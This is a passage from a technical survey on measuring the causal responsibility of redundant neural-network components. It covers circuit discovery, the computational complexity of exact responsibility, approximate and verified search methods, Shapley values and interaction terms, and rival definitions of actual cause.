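In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran such a test on groups of 12 neurons, trying all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models had to answer two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone. Replacing all 12 activations made the intermediate answer outscore the right one on 28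 of 32 questions across three small models, while replacing those of 12 random neurons never did.

On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. If we count only changes to the 12 neurons, the members of these subsets have responsibilities of 1/4, 1/7 and 1/8, and no other neuron in the group has a higher responsibility. Patching any one of them alone would not have changed the answer. The effects were mostly additive, since only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold.

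On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. The subsets act like the two inputs of an AND gate, because changing either one loses the original answer. If they were the two branches of an OR gate, changing only one would leave that answer in place. The subsets therefore overdetermine the new answer, "Simba", rather than the original one. Such pairs were more common when the right answer's original lead was small (13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 others), though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

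The weak point, as in *Perturbation Probing*, is the choice of candidates. Yavuz picked neurons by their measured individual effects and by gradient estimates. The three heads in our gate would score zero on both, so they would not be included in the exhaustive test.

### Greedy removal and unstable circuits

A greedy search such as ACDC needs no list, because it leaves each component out unless removing it damages the answer. Mueller considers greedy search a reasonable compromise when testing every combination is impossible. In the two-out-of-three gate, the search removes the first head without harm but can't then remove either of the others, so it discards one head and keeps two with the same responsibility. Repeating the search in different orders and pooling the results would recover all three.

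In practice, the order in which ACDC visits heads affects which edges it keeps. Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled this order within each layer of GPT-2 while keeping the task and threshold the same. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one.

Pooling all 608 edges would probably include some that don't matter, because circuits also vary for reasons unrelated to redundancy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores differ between inputs even when researchers calculate them with exact interventions, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that rephrasing the prompts can produce a substantially different circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that circuits found with the same settings but 12 different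 random seeds typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges, although they were about equally faithful.

Researchers have to test what different circuits do to find out whether they are interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying a sequence of tokens. They used common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with only one kind of token generally helped with the other kinds too. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that greedy pruning has to choose among redundant edges and that small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps.

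Some researchers evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its components, including edges that the search rejected. This common shortcut hides missing branches. In the same paper's experiments, it raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied many analytic choices, including the ablation method, the measure and the prompts. The resulting circuits resembled one another more than random circuits of the same size did, but their behavior was almost uncorrelated. Two searches that find different circuits may therefore have found interchangeable branches or quite different things, so the disagreement alone is not evidence of redundancy.

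### Searching again after removing a circuit

Another approach is to find a circuit, remove it from the model and search what is left. If the first search keeps one branch of an OR gate, the second should find the other. In the two-out-of-three gate, however, a greedy search finds two heads, and the third can't produce the answer alone once both are removed, so the second search finds nothing. Conditional co-ablation doesn't need the remaining heads to be sufficient, but its paper claims completeness only relative to the removal the researcher chose.

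*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched repeatedly for circuits in four models that had to choose between a living agent and an inanimate cause after phrases such as "The manuscript was annotated by the". The original circuits recovered at least 85% of the models' preference. Once those circuits were removed, a new search found none that recovered even 0.05%. The paper takes this as evidence against a strong, compact backup, but notes that finding a backup might require a different search objective, different prompts or a much larger set of edges.

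The experiment has two further limitations. The original circuits were large, with between 1,342 and 16,806 connections, so they may already have included both branches of any OR gate. One of the most important connections ran from the input to the first MLP layer, and removing it could disable a backup that relies on the same early processing, even if the backup's later components were intact.

After finding one circuit, Chen, Jin and colleagues search for another with a penalty on reusing the first circuit's edges, so some overlap is allowed. For the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time when every edge outside it was set to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that both are active mechanisms in the unmodified model, not backups.

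But success in isolation doesn't make the two circuits redundant. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second's edges, so the model should still work if the second can replace the first. Instead, the model's accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance. The 96 shared edges may be indispensable to both circuits, or the edges outside both circuits may interfere. Removing only the first circuit's unshared edges would help distinguish these explanations.

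## The cost of computing responsibility, and methods that approximate it

To find a component's exact degree of responsibility, a researcher has to find the smallest set of changes that makes the output depend on that component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. The table shows how many groups of components an exhaustive search of the model would have to remove, and how long this would take for one prompt at a hypothetical 1,000 forward passes per second.

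| Group size | Tests whether k is | Groups of heads | Time | Groups of neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 144 | 0.1 seconds | 36,864 | 37 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 10,296 | 10 seconds | 679 million | 8 days |
| 3 | 2 | 487,344 | 8 minutes | 8.3 trillion | 265 years |
| 4 | 3 | 17.2 million | 5 hours | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 million years |

Testing more prompts or replacement values multiplies these times. With three possible values for each component, each triple takes 27 runs. A researcher who cares about a single head needs far fewer runs, because only 143 pairs and 10,153 triples contain it.

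Chockler and colleagues call exhaustive search "quite feasible" for deciding whether a responsibility is at least 1/2 or 1/3, the values they expect to matter most in practice. It is feasible for GPT-2's attention heads, but searching all its neurons for responsibilities of 1/3 would take centuries.

### Lower bounds are cheap, upper bounds are not

Unless we say otherwise, we count only removals in this section and let the rest of the network respond normally. Suppose removing five heads together makes the model stop answering "Rome", but removing all of them except head A does not. Removing those four heads is then enough to make A critical, so A's responsibility is at least 1/5. These two runs establish the bound regardless of how the researcher found the five heads.

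Finding some flipping set is also easy, as long as removing all 144 heads destroys the answer. A binary search over the heads, listed in any order, starts by removing the first half. It then removes more of the list if the answer survives and less if it doesn't. In eight runs, it finds a head whose removal destroys the answer once all the heads before it are gone. If that head is 40th in the list, its responsibility is at least 1/40. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call the heads from the 40th onwards a quasi-minimal circuit, meaning one that works and has at least one component known to be indispensable to it.

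Such a bound can be much too low. In the earlier four-head circuit, the minimal flipping sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}. A search that ends at {B, C, D} shows only that B's responsibility is at least 1/3, but the true value is 1/2.

An upper bound requires proof that no smaller set works, which normally means testing all the smaller sets. A shortcut is available if two circuits with no components in common can each produce the answer alone, and if adding components never stops a circuit from producing it. Every flipping set must then include a component from each circuit, so no component can have a responsibility above 1/2. Three such circuits lower the limit to 1/3. The shortcut gives no useful limit for the two-out-of-three gate, even though each head's responsibility is 1/2, because every two heads form a sufficient circuit and any two of these circuits share a head.

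### How hard the problem is in the worst case

A cleverer algorithm might avoid some of this work, but results from complexity theory limit how much it could save in the worst case. They sort yes-or-no questions into classes:

- **NP:** if the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check quickly.
- **coNP:** if the answer is no, there is evidence that a computer can check quickly, such as a counterexample.
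- **Σ₂:** if the answer is yes, there is evidence, but checking it is itself a coNP question.
- **D₂:** the answer is yes only if one Σ₂ question has the answer yes and another has the answer no.

A question is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Nobody has found a fast general algorithm for the complete questions in any of these classes, and most computer scientists think none exists. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* gives the results for the two older Halpern–Pearl definitions:

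| Question | Original definition, two-valued variables | Original definition, any variables | Updated definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this single event a cause? | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Is this set of events a cause? | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise | D₂-complete |
| What is the degree of responsibility? | A few NP questions | A few Σ₂ questions | A few Σ₂ questions for a single event, or D₂ questions for a set |

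"A few" means that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The columns differ because of AC2(b), which requires the outcome to stay the same under the contingency while the candidate keeps its actual value. Under the original definition with two-valued variables, a single run can check this. With more values, the check must also cover every way of returning other variables to their actual values. The updated definition also requires checking every part of the contingency, so restricting variables to two values doesn't make the problem easier.

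The modified definition is easier to compute, as Strobel and colleagues note, because it has no part (b). A witness consists of the frozen components and the candidate's replacement value, and one run confirms it. Whether a single event is a cause is therefore an NP question. For a set of events, AC3 also requires checking that every smaller part fails, which is a coNP question. Both questions are one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than they are under the updated definition.

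Activations in a real network can take many values, so the harder complexity results for general variables would normally apply. They don't apply if we count only removals, each with one fixed replacement value. We can then check whether a proposed set of removals shows that a component's responsibility is at least 1/i by running the network twice, so deciding whether the responsibility is that high is in NP.

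Computing the degree of responsibility exactly is hard. Chockler and colleagues prove this using a classic hard problem, finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know one another. They show how to turn any such network into a logic circuit in which one input's responsibility is 1/(v − g + 1), where v is the number of people and g is the size of the largest group. A fast method for computing responsibility would therefore also solve the classic problem quickly.

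They also identify an easy case, in which each variable appears only once in the formula for the outcome. The algorithm then needs only one pass from the inputs to the output, recording at each gate the fewest changes that would flip the gate and the fewest that would make the candidate critical for it. The earlier ten-head network, H OR (S1 AND … AND S9), has this form.

Transformer heads rarely fit this pattern, because many later components read each head's output. Chockler and colleagues show that treating every use of a variable as a separate variable restores the pattern but changes the degrees of responsibility. Suppose y = (P AND Q) OR (P AND R), and P, Q and R are all on. Head P has responsibility 1, but each of its two connections has only 1/2, since the other connection can keep y on. Circuit searches that remove connections instead of heads also treat each use separately, so their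 results don't directly give a head's responsibility.

### Hardness results for neurons

Finding the highest responsibility in a network requires finding the smallest flipping set. Adolfi and colleagues studied this search problem for neurons in a multilayer perceptron and proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether ablating some set of at most u neurons would change the output on a given input.

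The problem stays hard even when u is small and the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. Exhaustive search takes roughly nᵘ runs for n neurons. The result makes it very unlikely that any algorithm could always reduce this to something like 2ᵘ × n², which would be manageable for small u. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee to solve the problem approximately, by finding a flipping set whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

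An upper bound on responsibility corresponds to what Adolfi and colleagues call circuit robustness, which means that the output survives the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a chosen list. Checking this is coNP-complete, but it is manageable if the list is short. A list of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, which would take 17 minutes to test at the rate assumed above. Yavuz ran this kind of test on all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. But the guarantee covers only groups drawn from the list. A neuron with responsibility 1/4 within the list could have a higher responsibility in the whole network, because a smaller contingency might include neurons outside the list.

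All these results concern the worst case, so they show that some networks are hard to analyse but don't establish that GPT-2 is one of them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

### Using a solver

Chockler and colleagues' proof that computing responsibility takes only a few NP questions also provides an algorithm. A researcher uses a solver to check whether a head's responsibility is at least 1/72, then repeatedly halves the range of possible values with further checks. For 144 heads, this takes at most eight questions. Because the questions are in NP, the researcher can translate them into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist, as Adolfi and colleagues point out for ablation.

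Each question may take a very long time to answer, because the solver has to handle the whole network's equations. Strobel and colleagues tested a solver-based method, which finds causes by integer programming, on networks with only 480 hidden units. With a limit of 180 seconds, it failed on 89% of runs with eight input variables and on every run with ten or more.

### Branch-and-bound

Strobel and colleagues' own algorithm does better by ruling out many contingencies at once. Its candidate causes are two-valued input features, and a causal model describes how they affect one another. For each candidate cause, the search has four steps:

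1. Switch the candidate to its opposite value. Mark every other feature as undecided, meaning that it may either follow its equation or stay frozen at its actual value.
2. Give each undecided feature the range of values that these two options allow. Pass the ranges through the causal model and then through each layer of the network, to get a range that contains every possible output.
3. If the whole range counts as the same outcome, discard all these contingencies together. If the whole range counts as a different outcome, the candidate is a cause.
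4. If the range includes both outcomes, choose one undecided feature and split the search into two cases, one where it follows its equation and one where it is frozen. Repeat from step 2 for each case.

The algorithm tries small candidates first and skips any set that contains a known cause, which enforces AC3. After finding one contingency, it keeps searching until it has found the smallest, which is needed to calculate responsibility.

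In the earlier loan example, a score of at least 0.5 counts as high risk. For the candidate "high income", the first output range runs from 0.08 to 1.00. It includes scores on both sides of 0.5, so it doesn't show whether high income is a cause. After two rounds of splitting, all four ranges lie above 0.5, so high income is not a cause. The algorithm has ruled out 16 contingencies without testing each one.

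Changing "high expenses" lowers the score to 0.41, so this feature is a cause with an empty contingency. "Negative cashflow" is a cause only if "unsecured exposure" stays frozen at its actual value. By our calculation, high expenses has responsibility 1, and negative cashflow has responsibility 1 if frozen variables don't count as changes and 1/2 if they do.

The branch-and-bound algorithm completed every run with up to 28 features. With 28, there are 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations of candidate and contingency, and its median time was 34.5 seconds. It failed on a third of the runs with 30 features and on all of them with 34. Exhaustive search took a median of 92.0 seconds with 20 features, compared with 5.8 seconds for branch-and-bound, and it ran out of time with 22 or more. Limiting branch-and-bound to causes of at most eight features let it solve some problems with 56, but such a limit would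 miss about 40% of the causes that a full search finds.

In a separate test with ten features, the algorithm's running time hardly changed when the researchers varied the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units. The running time depends instead on n, the number of variables that can be causes or contingencies. In the worst case it grows as 3ⁿ, because each variable can be changed, frozen or left to follow its equation.

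If the variables were GPT-2's 144 heads instead of input features, 3ⁿ would be about 5 × 10⁶⁸. The algorithm would have to discard enormous regions at a time, which would be harder than for input features because the ranges would have to pass through attention and layer normalization, and the published method handles only simpler layers. Ranges also tend to widen from layer to layer, so more would include both outcomes and need splitting. Strobel and colleagues tried a method that gives narrower ranges, but each calculation took so much longer that the search as a whole was no faster.

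Activations are also continuous, and Strobel and colleagues warn that the search for every cause is no longer finite if variables can take any value. A researcher could keep it finite by allowing each head's output only three states: replaced by one fixed value, frozen at its actual value, or recomputed from its inputs.

### Circuits with formal guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar verification tools to internal components. They search for circuits in small image classifiers, using neurons as the components for one dataset and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for three others. They prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every image within a small distance of those in a sample, whereas an ordinary test compares the outputs only on the sample itself. To do this, they join the circuit and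 the full model into one network with a shared input, and use a verifier to bound the difference between the outputs.

The guarantee can also cover the replacement values. The verifier checks every value the removed components could take across a region of images, instead of setting them to zero or an average. This is useful because a component's responsibility can otherwise change with the ablation method.

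Circuits found by sampling often failed these tests. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of images of everyday objects, their robustness to changes in the image was 46.5%, compared with 100% for the proved circuits. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 filters instead of 16, but each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling.

Hadad and colleagues also search for blocking sets, groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If adding components never makes a circuit less faithful, a blocking set is the same as a flipping set whose outcome is "the circuit stays faithful". They search for these sets in order of size, up to triples, as in the earlier search for flipping sets. They then compute a minimum hitting set, which is the smallest collection of components that includes a member of every blocking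 set. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this collection, and if the collection is itself faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit.

In the four-head circuit, testing single heads and pairs finds {A, B} and {A, C}. Head A belongs to both, so these sets show only that the smallest circuit has at least one head. But A can't produce the answer alone, so the search continues to triples and finds {B, C, D}. No single head belongs to all three sets, so at least two heads are necessary. A and B together include a member of each set and produce the answer, so no smaller circuit exists.

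Hadad and colleagues don't calculate degrees of responsibility, but the flipping-set rule gives them from a list of blocking sets. Because the experiments tested sets of no more than three components, any component that appeared in no blocking set has a responsibility of at most 1/4. These values would measure responsibility for keeping the circuit faithful over a whole region of images, which is a stricter outcome than getting one answer correct.

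The method assumes that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Without this assumption, a greedy search can stop too early. In a simplified version of the paper's example, one component computes the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one at a time keeps them all, even though the first is enough alone. Hadad and colleagues prove that the assumption holds if the test covers a wide enough range of replacement values and any two partial activation patterns in that range can occur together. The second condition is hard to meet because many combinations of activations never occur on a real input.

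### Approximate methods and existing applications

Some methods that need less computation give up these guarantees. Strobel and colleagues describe a method by Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2025) that finds several causes of an image classifier's decision by querying the classifier repeatedly. It needs no access to the network's weights, but it treats the input features as independent. This is often reasonable for images, because covering one part of a picture doesn't change the pixels elsewhere. Later attention heads depend on earlier ones, so a version for heads would have to either recompute the later heads after each removal or explicitly freeze them.

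Strobel and colleagues also mention a gradient-based search by Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi (2026), which can miss causes. If it were applied to heads, it would tend to miss the inputs of a flat OR gate, as other gradient methods do.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* replaces the yes-or-no definition with a score based on probabilities. The researcher chooses one distribution for selecting variables and another for their alternative values. The paper proves that, for one natural choice of distributions, the framework's results agree with Halpern's definition on whether an event was necessary. The framework also measures sufficiency, which this agreement does not cover.

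Testing random contingencies also takes little compute, but it can easily miss a rare one. Suppose a head becomes critical only when two particular other heads are off. By our calculation, 1,000 random pairs of other heads have only a 9% chance of including the right one. Finding a contingency that makes the head critical therefore gives a lower bound on its responsibility, but failing to find one provides little evidence about the upper bound.

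We found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that calculates degree of responsibility for attention heads or neurons, although our search was limited. Some papers use the word more loosely. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* looks for the "responsible" heads and neurons in five models by ranking them by the effect of ablating them. In four models, a classifier built on the top-ranked neuron had an AUC of at least 0.969, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for random neurons. In the fifth, the top-ranked neuron did no better than a random one, although the head as a whole worked well. The paper suggests that several neurons in that head carry overlapping versions of the same signal. Testing every pair of neurons could check this, because a head with 128 neurons has only 8,128 pairs.

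## Other rules for dividing credit among redundant components

Degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest contingency that makes a component critical, whereas the Shapley value takes every contingency into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players.

### The Shapley value

To apply the Shapley value to a network, a researcher treats components as players and writes V(S) for the output when only the components in S are on. The researcher then turns the components on one at a time and credits each with the change in V when it comes on. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! possible orders:

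φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where the sum runs over the orders and S is the set of components that come before i.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four properties that no other rule combines:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the effect of all the components together.
- **Symmetry:** components that contribute equally to every group have equal values.
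- **Dummy player:** a component that never contributes anything has a value of 0.
- **Additivity:** if the outcome is the sum of two measures, a component's value is the sum of its values for each.

Unlike degree of responsibility, the Shapley value can divide a fixed amount, because its shares always add up to the total (a property called efficiency). If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle with rocks, the Shapley value assigns $50 to each of them, whether one rock was enough or both were necessary.

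The table shows our calculations for three cases in which every component is active. The outcome is 1 if the answer (or the election result) occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An absent voter counts as a vote for the other side.

| Case | Effect of removing one | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of n components | 0 | 1/n | 1/n |
| AND of n components | 1 | 1 | 1/n |
| 11–0 vote | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

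The Shapley value always divides the total equally among interchangeable components, so it gives them the same shares in an OR as in an AND, even though an OR still works after losing one component and an AND fails.

Responsibility and the Shapley value differ most clearly when components are unequal. Suppose heads A, B, C and D add 5, 3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, and the model answers "Rome" if the total is at least 6. Removing any one head doesn't change the answer. The minimal sets whose removal changes it are {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, C, D}. Every head belongs to one of these pairs, so each has responsibility 1/2.

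A head's Shapley value here is the probability that it brings the total up to the threshold when the heads are turned on in a random order. A does this if it comes second or third. If it comes first, the total is only 5, and if it comes last, the other three have already reached 6. A's Shapley value is therefore 1/2. B, C and D get 1/6 each despite their different strengths, because any one of them is enough alongside A and all three are needed without it. If the outcome were the logit difference itself, the Shapley values would be 5, 3, 2 and 1, the same as the effects of single ablation.

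Single ablation tests whether the model still works without a given head. Degree of responsibility measures how many other components would have to fail before that head became indispensable. The Shapley value divides the whole effect among the heads, taking into account situations in which most of them are off.

The Shapley value can also be negative. In the earlier network where A adds 3, B adds 1 and N subtracts 2, the Shapley values for "Rome" are 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6 by our calculation. N's degree of responsibility is 0, the same as an idle head's. But the Shapley value doesn't reveal preemption. It depends only on the output after each set of removals, so a primary head and its silent backup get 1/2 each, just as they would if both were active.

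### Averaging over every cause

Triantafyllou and colleagues also look beyond the smallest contingency, but without giving up actual causes. Their extended version of Chockler and Halpern's measure lists every pair of a cause and a witness, calculates m/k for each, and takes a weighted average:

Σ b × (m/k) / Σ b,

where b is the weight of each pair. A pair in which the agent plays no part counts as 0.

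In the simplest version, each cause counts once. The next table shows the results for the four heads above and for the earlier ten-head network, where the answer occurs if H is on or if S1 to S9 are all on. We calculated these results ourselves, using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause.

| Head | Degree of responsibility | Average over causes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
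| B, C and D, each | 1/2 | 5/24 | 1/6 |
| H | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| S1 to S9, each | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/90 |

Both alternatives separate H from the S heads.

Other versions count a cause again for each alternative action or contingency that establishes it, or give more weight to changes that improve the outcome more. Triantafyllou and colleagues compared these versions on a team card game. In one drawn game, one agent had two opening moves that would each have won, and its partner had three. Counting the alternatives shifted responsibility towards the partner. If we counted them in a neural network, each head's responsibility would depend on how many replacement values the researcher tried for it, so counting each cause once seems safer.

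An average is also more sensitive to doubtful causes. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in a man's water or his wine, and an assassin who sees his choice always poisons the other drink. If the bodyguard chooses the water, the Halpern–Pearl definition counts his choice as a cause of the man's death, because the man would have lived if the antidote had gone in the wine and the poison had stayed there. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. When they removed causes of this kind, the averages could change substantially, but Chockler and Halpern's measure changed in only one of 250 games. Using only the best contingency loses information but makes the measure more stable.

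### Shapley values in trained networks

Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every subset of components. This is practical for a small group, such as the six "an" neurons, for which Shilov and colleagues ran all 64 subsets. For larger groups, researchers estimate the values from a random sample of orders, as Dixit and colleagues did for three types of network.

The smallest networks classified handwritten digits and had up to 200 hidden neurons. The researchers trained some of them with regularization, a penalty on large weights, and repeated each configuration ten times. In the 200-neuron networks, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance in regularized networks, but only to 50% in unregularized ones. Removing the other 160 neurons did not change the accuracy of the regularized networks and slightly reduced that of the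 unregularized networks.

Dixit and colleagues conclude that neurons contribute more evenly in networks trained without regularization, and that these networks are more robust. They measure evenness with an index based on Shapley values, which is 1 when all neurons contribute equally. But the index would be 1 for both an OR and an AND of equal neurons, so the evidence for robustness comes from the removal experiments.

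They also studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each have eight subnetworks called experts. For each token, the model uses two experts per layer. The researchers estimated values for all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders, using arithmetic, language identification and questions about capital cities. This took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

One expert in an early layer was important for every kind of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer had no significant effect. Dixit and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy. But the seven can't replace the important expert, so they may be unnecessary for these tasks.

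The researchers then ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic and removed some of them before testing the model on mathematical word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of the problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

The Shapley values don't establish whether the 70 low-ranked experts are redundant. An expert would have a low value if it hardly mattered, but also if 69 others could perform the same function equally well. Comparing the loss from removing the experts together with the losses from removing each one alone would help distinguish these cases. The values also reflect badly damaged models, since on average half of the other experts are still off when a given expert is turned on. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual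 values can't reveal overlapping functions, and suggest measuring interactions between pairs of experts.

### Interaction terms

*Conditional Co-Ablation* defines interactions for groups of any size with a formula called the Möbius transform. Let δ(A) be the effect of removing every component in A from the intact model. The interaction of a group T is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) × δ(A),

where the sum runs over all subsets A of T. For a single component, this is its ordinary ablation effect. For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two single effects. For three components, the formula subtracts the three pair effects from the joint effect and adds back the three single effects. The interactions of all the subsets of a group, including single components, add up to the effect of removing the whole group.

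We calculated the terms for four small networks with every head on. The first three use a yes-or-no outcome, and the last uses the logit difference.

| Network | Each single term | Each pair term | Triple term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two heads | 0 | 1 | None |
| AND of two heads | 1 | −1 | None |
| Any two of three heads needed | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Two heads that add 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 0 | None |

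In the two-head OR, both single effects are 0 and the pair term accounts for the whole effect. The pair term's sign depends on the starting point. If a researcher starts with both heads off, restoring either head alone has an effect of 1, and so does restoring both, which makes the pair term −1.

These terms also explain why *Conditional Co-Ablation* can find backups by measuring how a head's effect grows. Removing head u after a set S has an effect of δ(S and u) − δ(S). The subtraction cancels every term that doesn't include u, leaving u's original effect plus its interactions with the members of S, singly and in groups. The growth in u's effect is therefore the sum of those interactions.

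In the two-head OR, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 1, and this increase equals the pair term. Interactions can also cancel. If the model needs any two of heads A, B and C to produce the answer, removing either A or C alone raises B's effect from 0 to 1. Removing both A and C already loses the answer, so B's effect is 0. B's pair terms with A and C are each 1 and the three-way term is −2, so they sum to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A search that removes too many primary heads at once can therefore miss a component that removing fewer would reveal.

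Responsibility and the Shapley value use the same interactions differently. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. For a yes-or-no outcome that meets the three conditions of the flipping-set rule, a component's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that includes it and has a nonzero interaction. This is because every minimal flipping set has an interaction of 1, and each member of a group with a nonzero interaction belongs to a minimal flipping set within that group.

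The published averages for GPT-2's indirect-object task are enough to divide credit between the name-movers and their documented backups. Removing the name-movers alone has an effect of 0.28, removing the backups alone has an effect of 0.30, and removing both has an effect of 1.30, so the interaction between the groups is 0.72. Adding half of this to each single effect gives Shapley values of 0.64 for the name-movers and 0.66 for the backups.

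This split is nearly equal, even though in the intact model the name-movers directly contribute far more than the backups. The Shapley values reflect what each group can do when the other is missing, so they are a poor guide to which group produced the answer.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic effects

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, divides the effect of a group by the kind of control its members have. Let M(A) be the largest difference that setting A can make to the expected outcome while other variables vary as usual. For two heads A and B, the parts are:

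- **Redundant:** the smaller of M(A) and M(B).
- **Unique to one head:** that head's M minus the redundant part.
- **Synergistic:** whatever remains of M(A and B), the largest difference that setting both can make.

Suppose each head in an OR gate is on with probability p. Setting A to 1 guarantees the answer, while setting it to 0 leaves the answer with probability p, so M(A) is 1 − p. M(B) is also 1 − p, and setting both heads can change the probability of the answer by 1. The redundant part is therefore 1 − p, the synergistic part is p, and neither head has a unique part. In an AND gate, the redundant part is p and the synergistic part is 1 − p.

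If the heads in the OR gate are on 10% of the time, 90% of their joint effect is redundant, because either head can usually switch the answer on. If they are on 90% of the time, 90% of the effect is synergistic, because switching the answer off usually requires changing both heads. So two heads that overdetermine an answer on nearly every prompt would count as mostly synergistic. Denoising and noising give different results for the same reason, since denoising one head can restore the answer but removing it requires noising both.

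Jansma tested the method on a language model that rates how positive a text is, varying the input words rather than the model's components. Across 25 opening phrases such as "this movie is", the effect of adding "horribly bad" was strongly redundant, since both words are negative. The effect of "not bad" was strongly synergistic, and the effect of "really bad" came mainly from "bad".

The method can mislabel additive heads. If two heads each add 3 to the logit difference, M is 3 for each head and 6 for the pair. By our calculation, the method labels 3 points redundant, 3 synergistic and none unique, even though neither head affects what the other contributes. The interaction term is correctly 0. The mislabeling comes from the rule that treats effects of equal size as shared. Jansma acknowledges that critics find this kind of rule too simple, and the framework allows other rules. The number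 of parts also grows quickly, from 4 for two variables to 166 for four, which limits the method to about five variables.

### Rival definitions of a cause

Other definitions of actual cause avoid the Halpern–Pearl contingencies. The best known is the NESS (Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set) test, which comes from Richard Wright's work on law. Beckers expresses it in terms of causal models in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that actually happened and together guarantee the outcome, but don't guarantee it without that event.

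In the two-head OR, A1 being on is enough to guarantee "Rome", so A1 forms a sufficient set by itself. Without A1, that set is empty and no longer guarantees the answer, so A1 is a cause, and A2 is a cause for the same reason. For indirect causes, every link in the chain has to pass the test.

Such chains can give absurd results. Suppose someone has removed a primary head P, and its backup B produces the answer. P's absence helps guarantee that B is on, and B guarantees the answer, so P's absence counts as a cause of the answer. Beckers gives the example of an assassin who doesn't shoot, which leads a second assassin to kill the victim. His counterfactual version, CNESS, also requires that some alternative value of the cause would not have produced the outcome along the same path or part of it. If P had been on, it would have produced the answer directly, and this direct path is part of the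 path from P through B to the answer, so P's absence is not a cause.

Beckers also uses the example of the loaded gun against the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. In its network version, y = (A AND B) OR C, where only B can use what A writes. Suppose C now switches on exactly when B is off. If A is on and B is off, C produces the answer. Turning A off and B on would lose the answer, but making either change alone would not. Under the modified definition, A is therefore part of a cause, even though no component used its output. CNESS excludes A because A could help guarantee the answer only if B were on. So counting every part of a cause as a cause can add irrelevant heads to a list of causes.

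Beckers grades responsibility by adding two numbers. The first is how much an action raises the probability of the outcome, and the second is α times how much it raises the probability of causing the outcome. Beckers takes these probabilities from an agent's beliefs, but for a network they could be frequencies over prompts. If two redundant heads are always on together, removing one never changes the answer, so the first number is 0 and each head scores α. The researcher has to choose α, so the score depends on how much they decide redundant causes should count.

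Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, instead remove enough information about what happened that the model no longer determines whether the outcome occurs. An event is a cause if adding it back makes the outcome certain, and if this remains true when other variables take their actual values. In the two-head OR, we remove the information about both heads' states and the answer. Setting A1 to 1 then guarantees the answer, and so does setting A2 to 1, so we can count both heads as causes without supposing that either was off.

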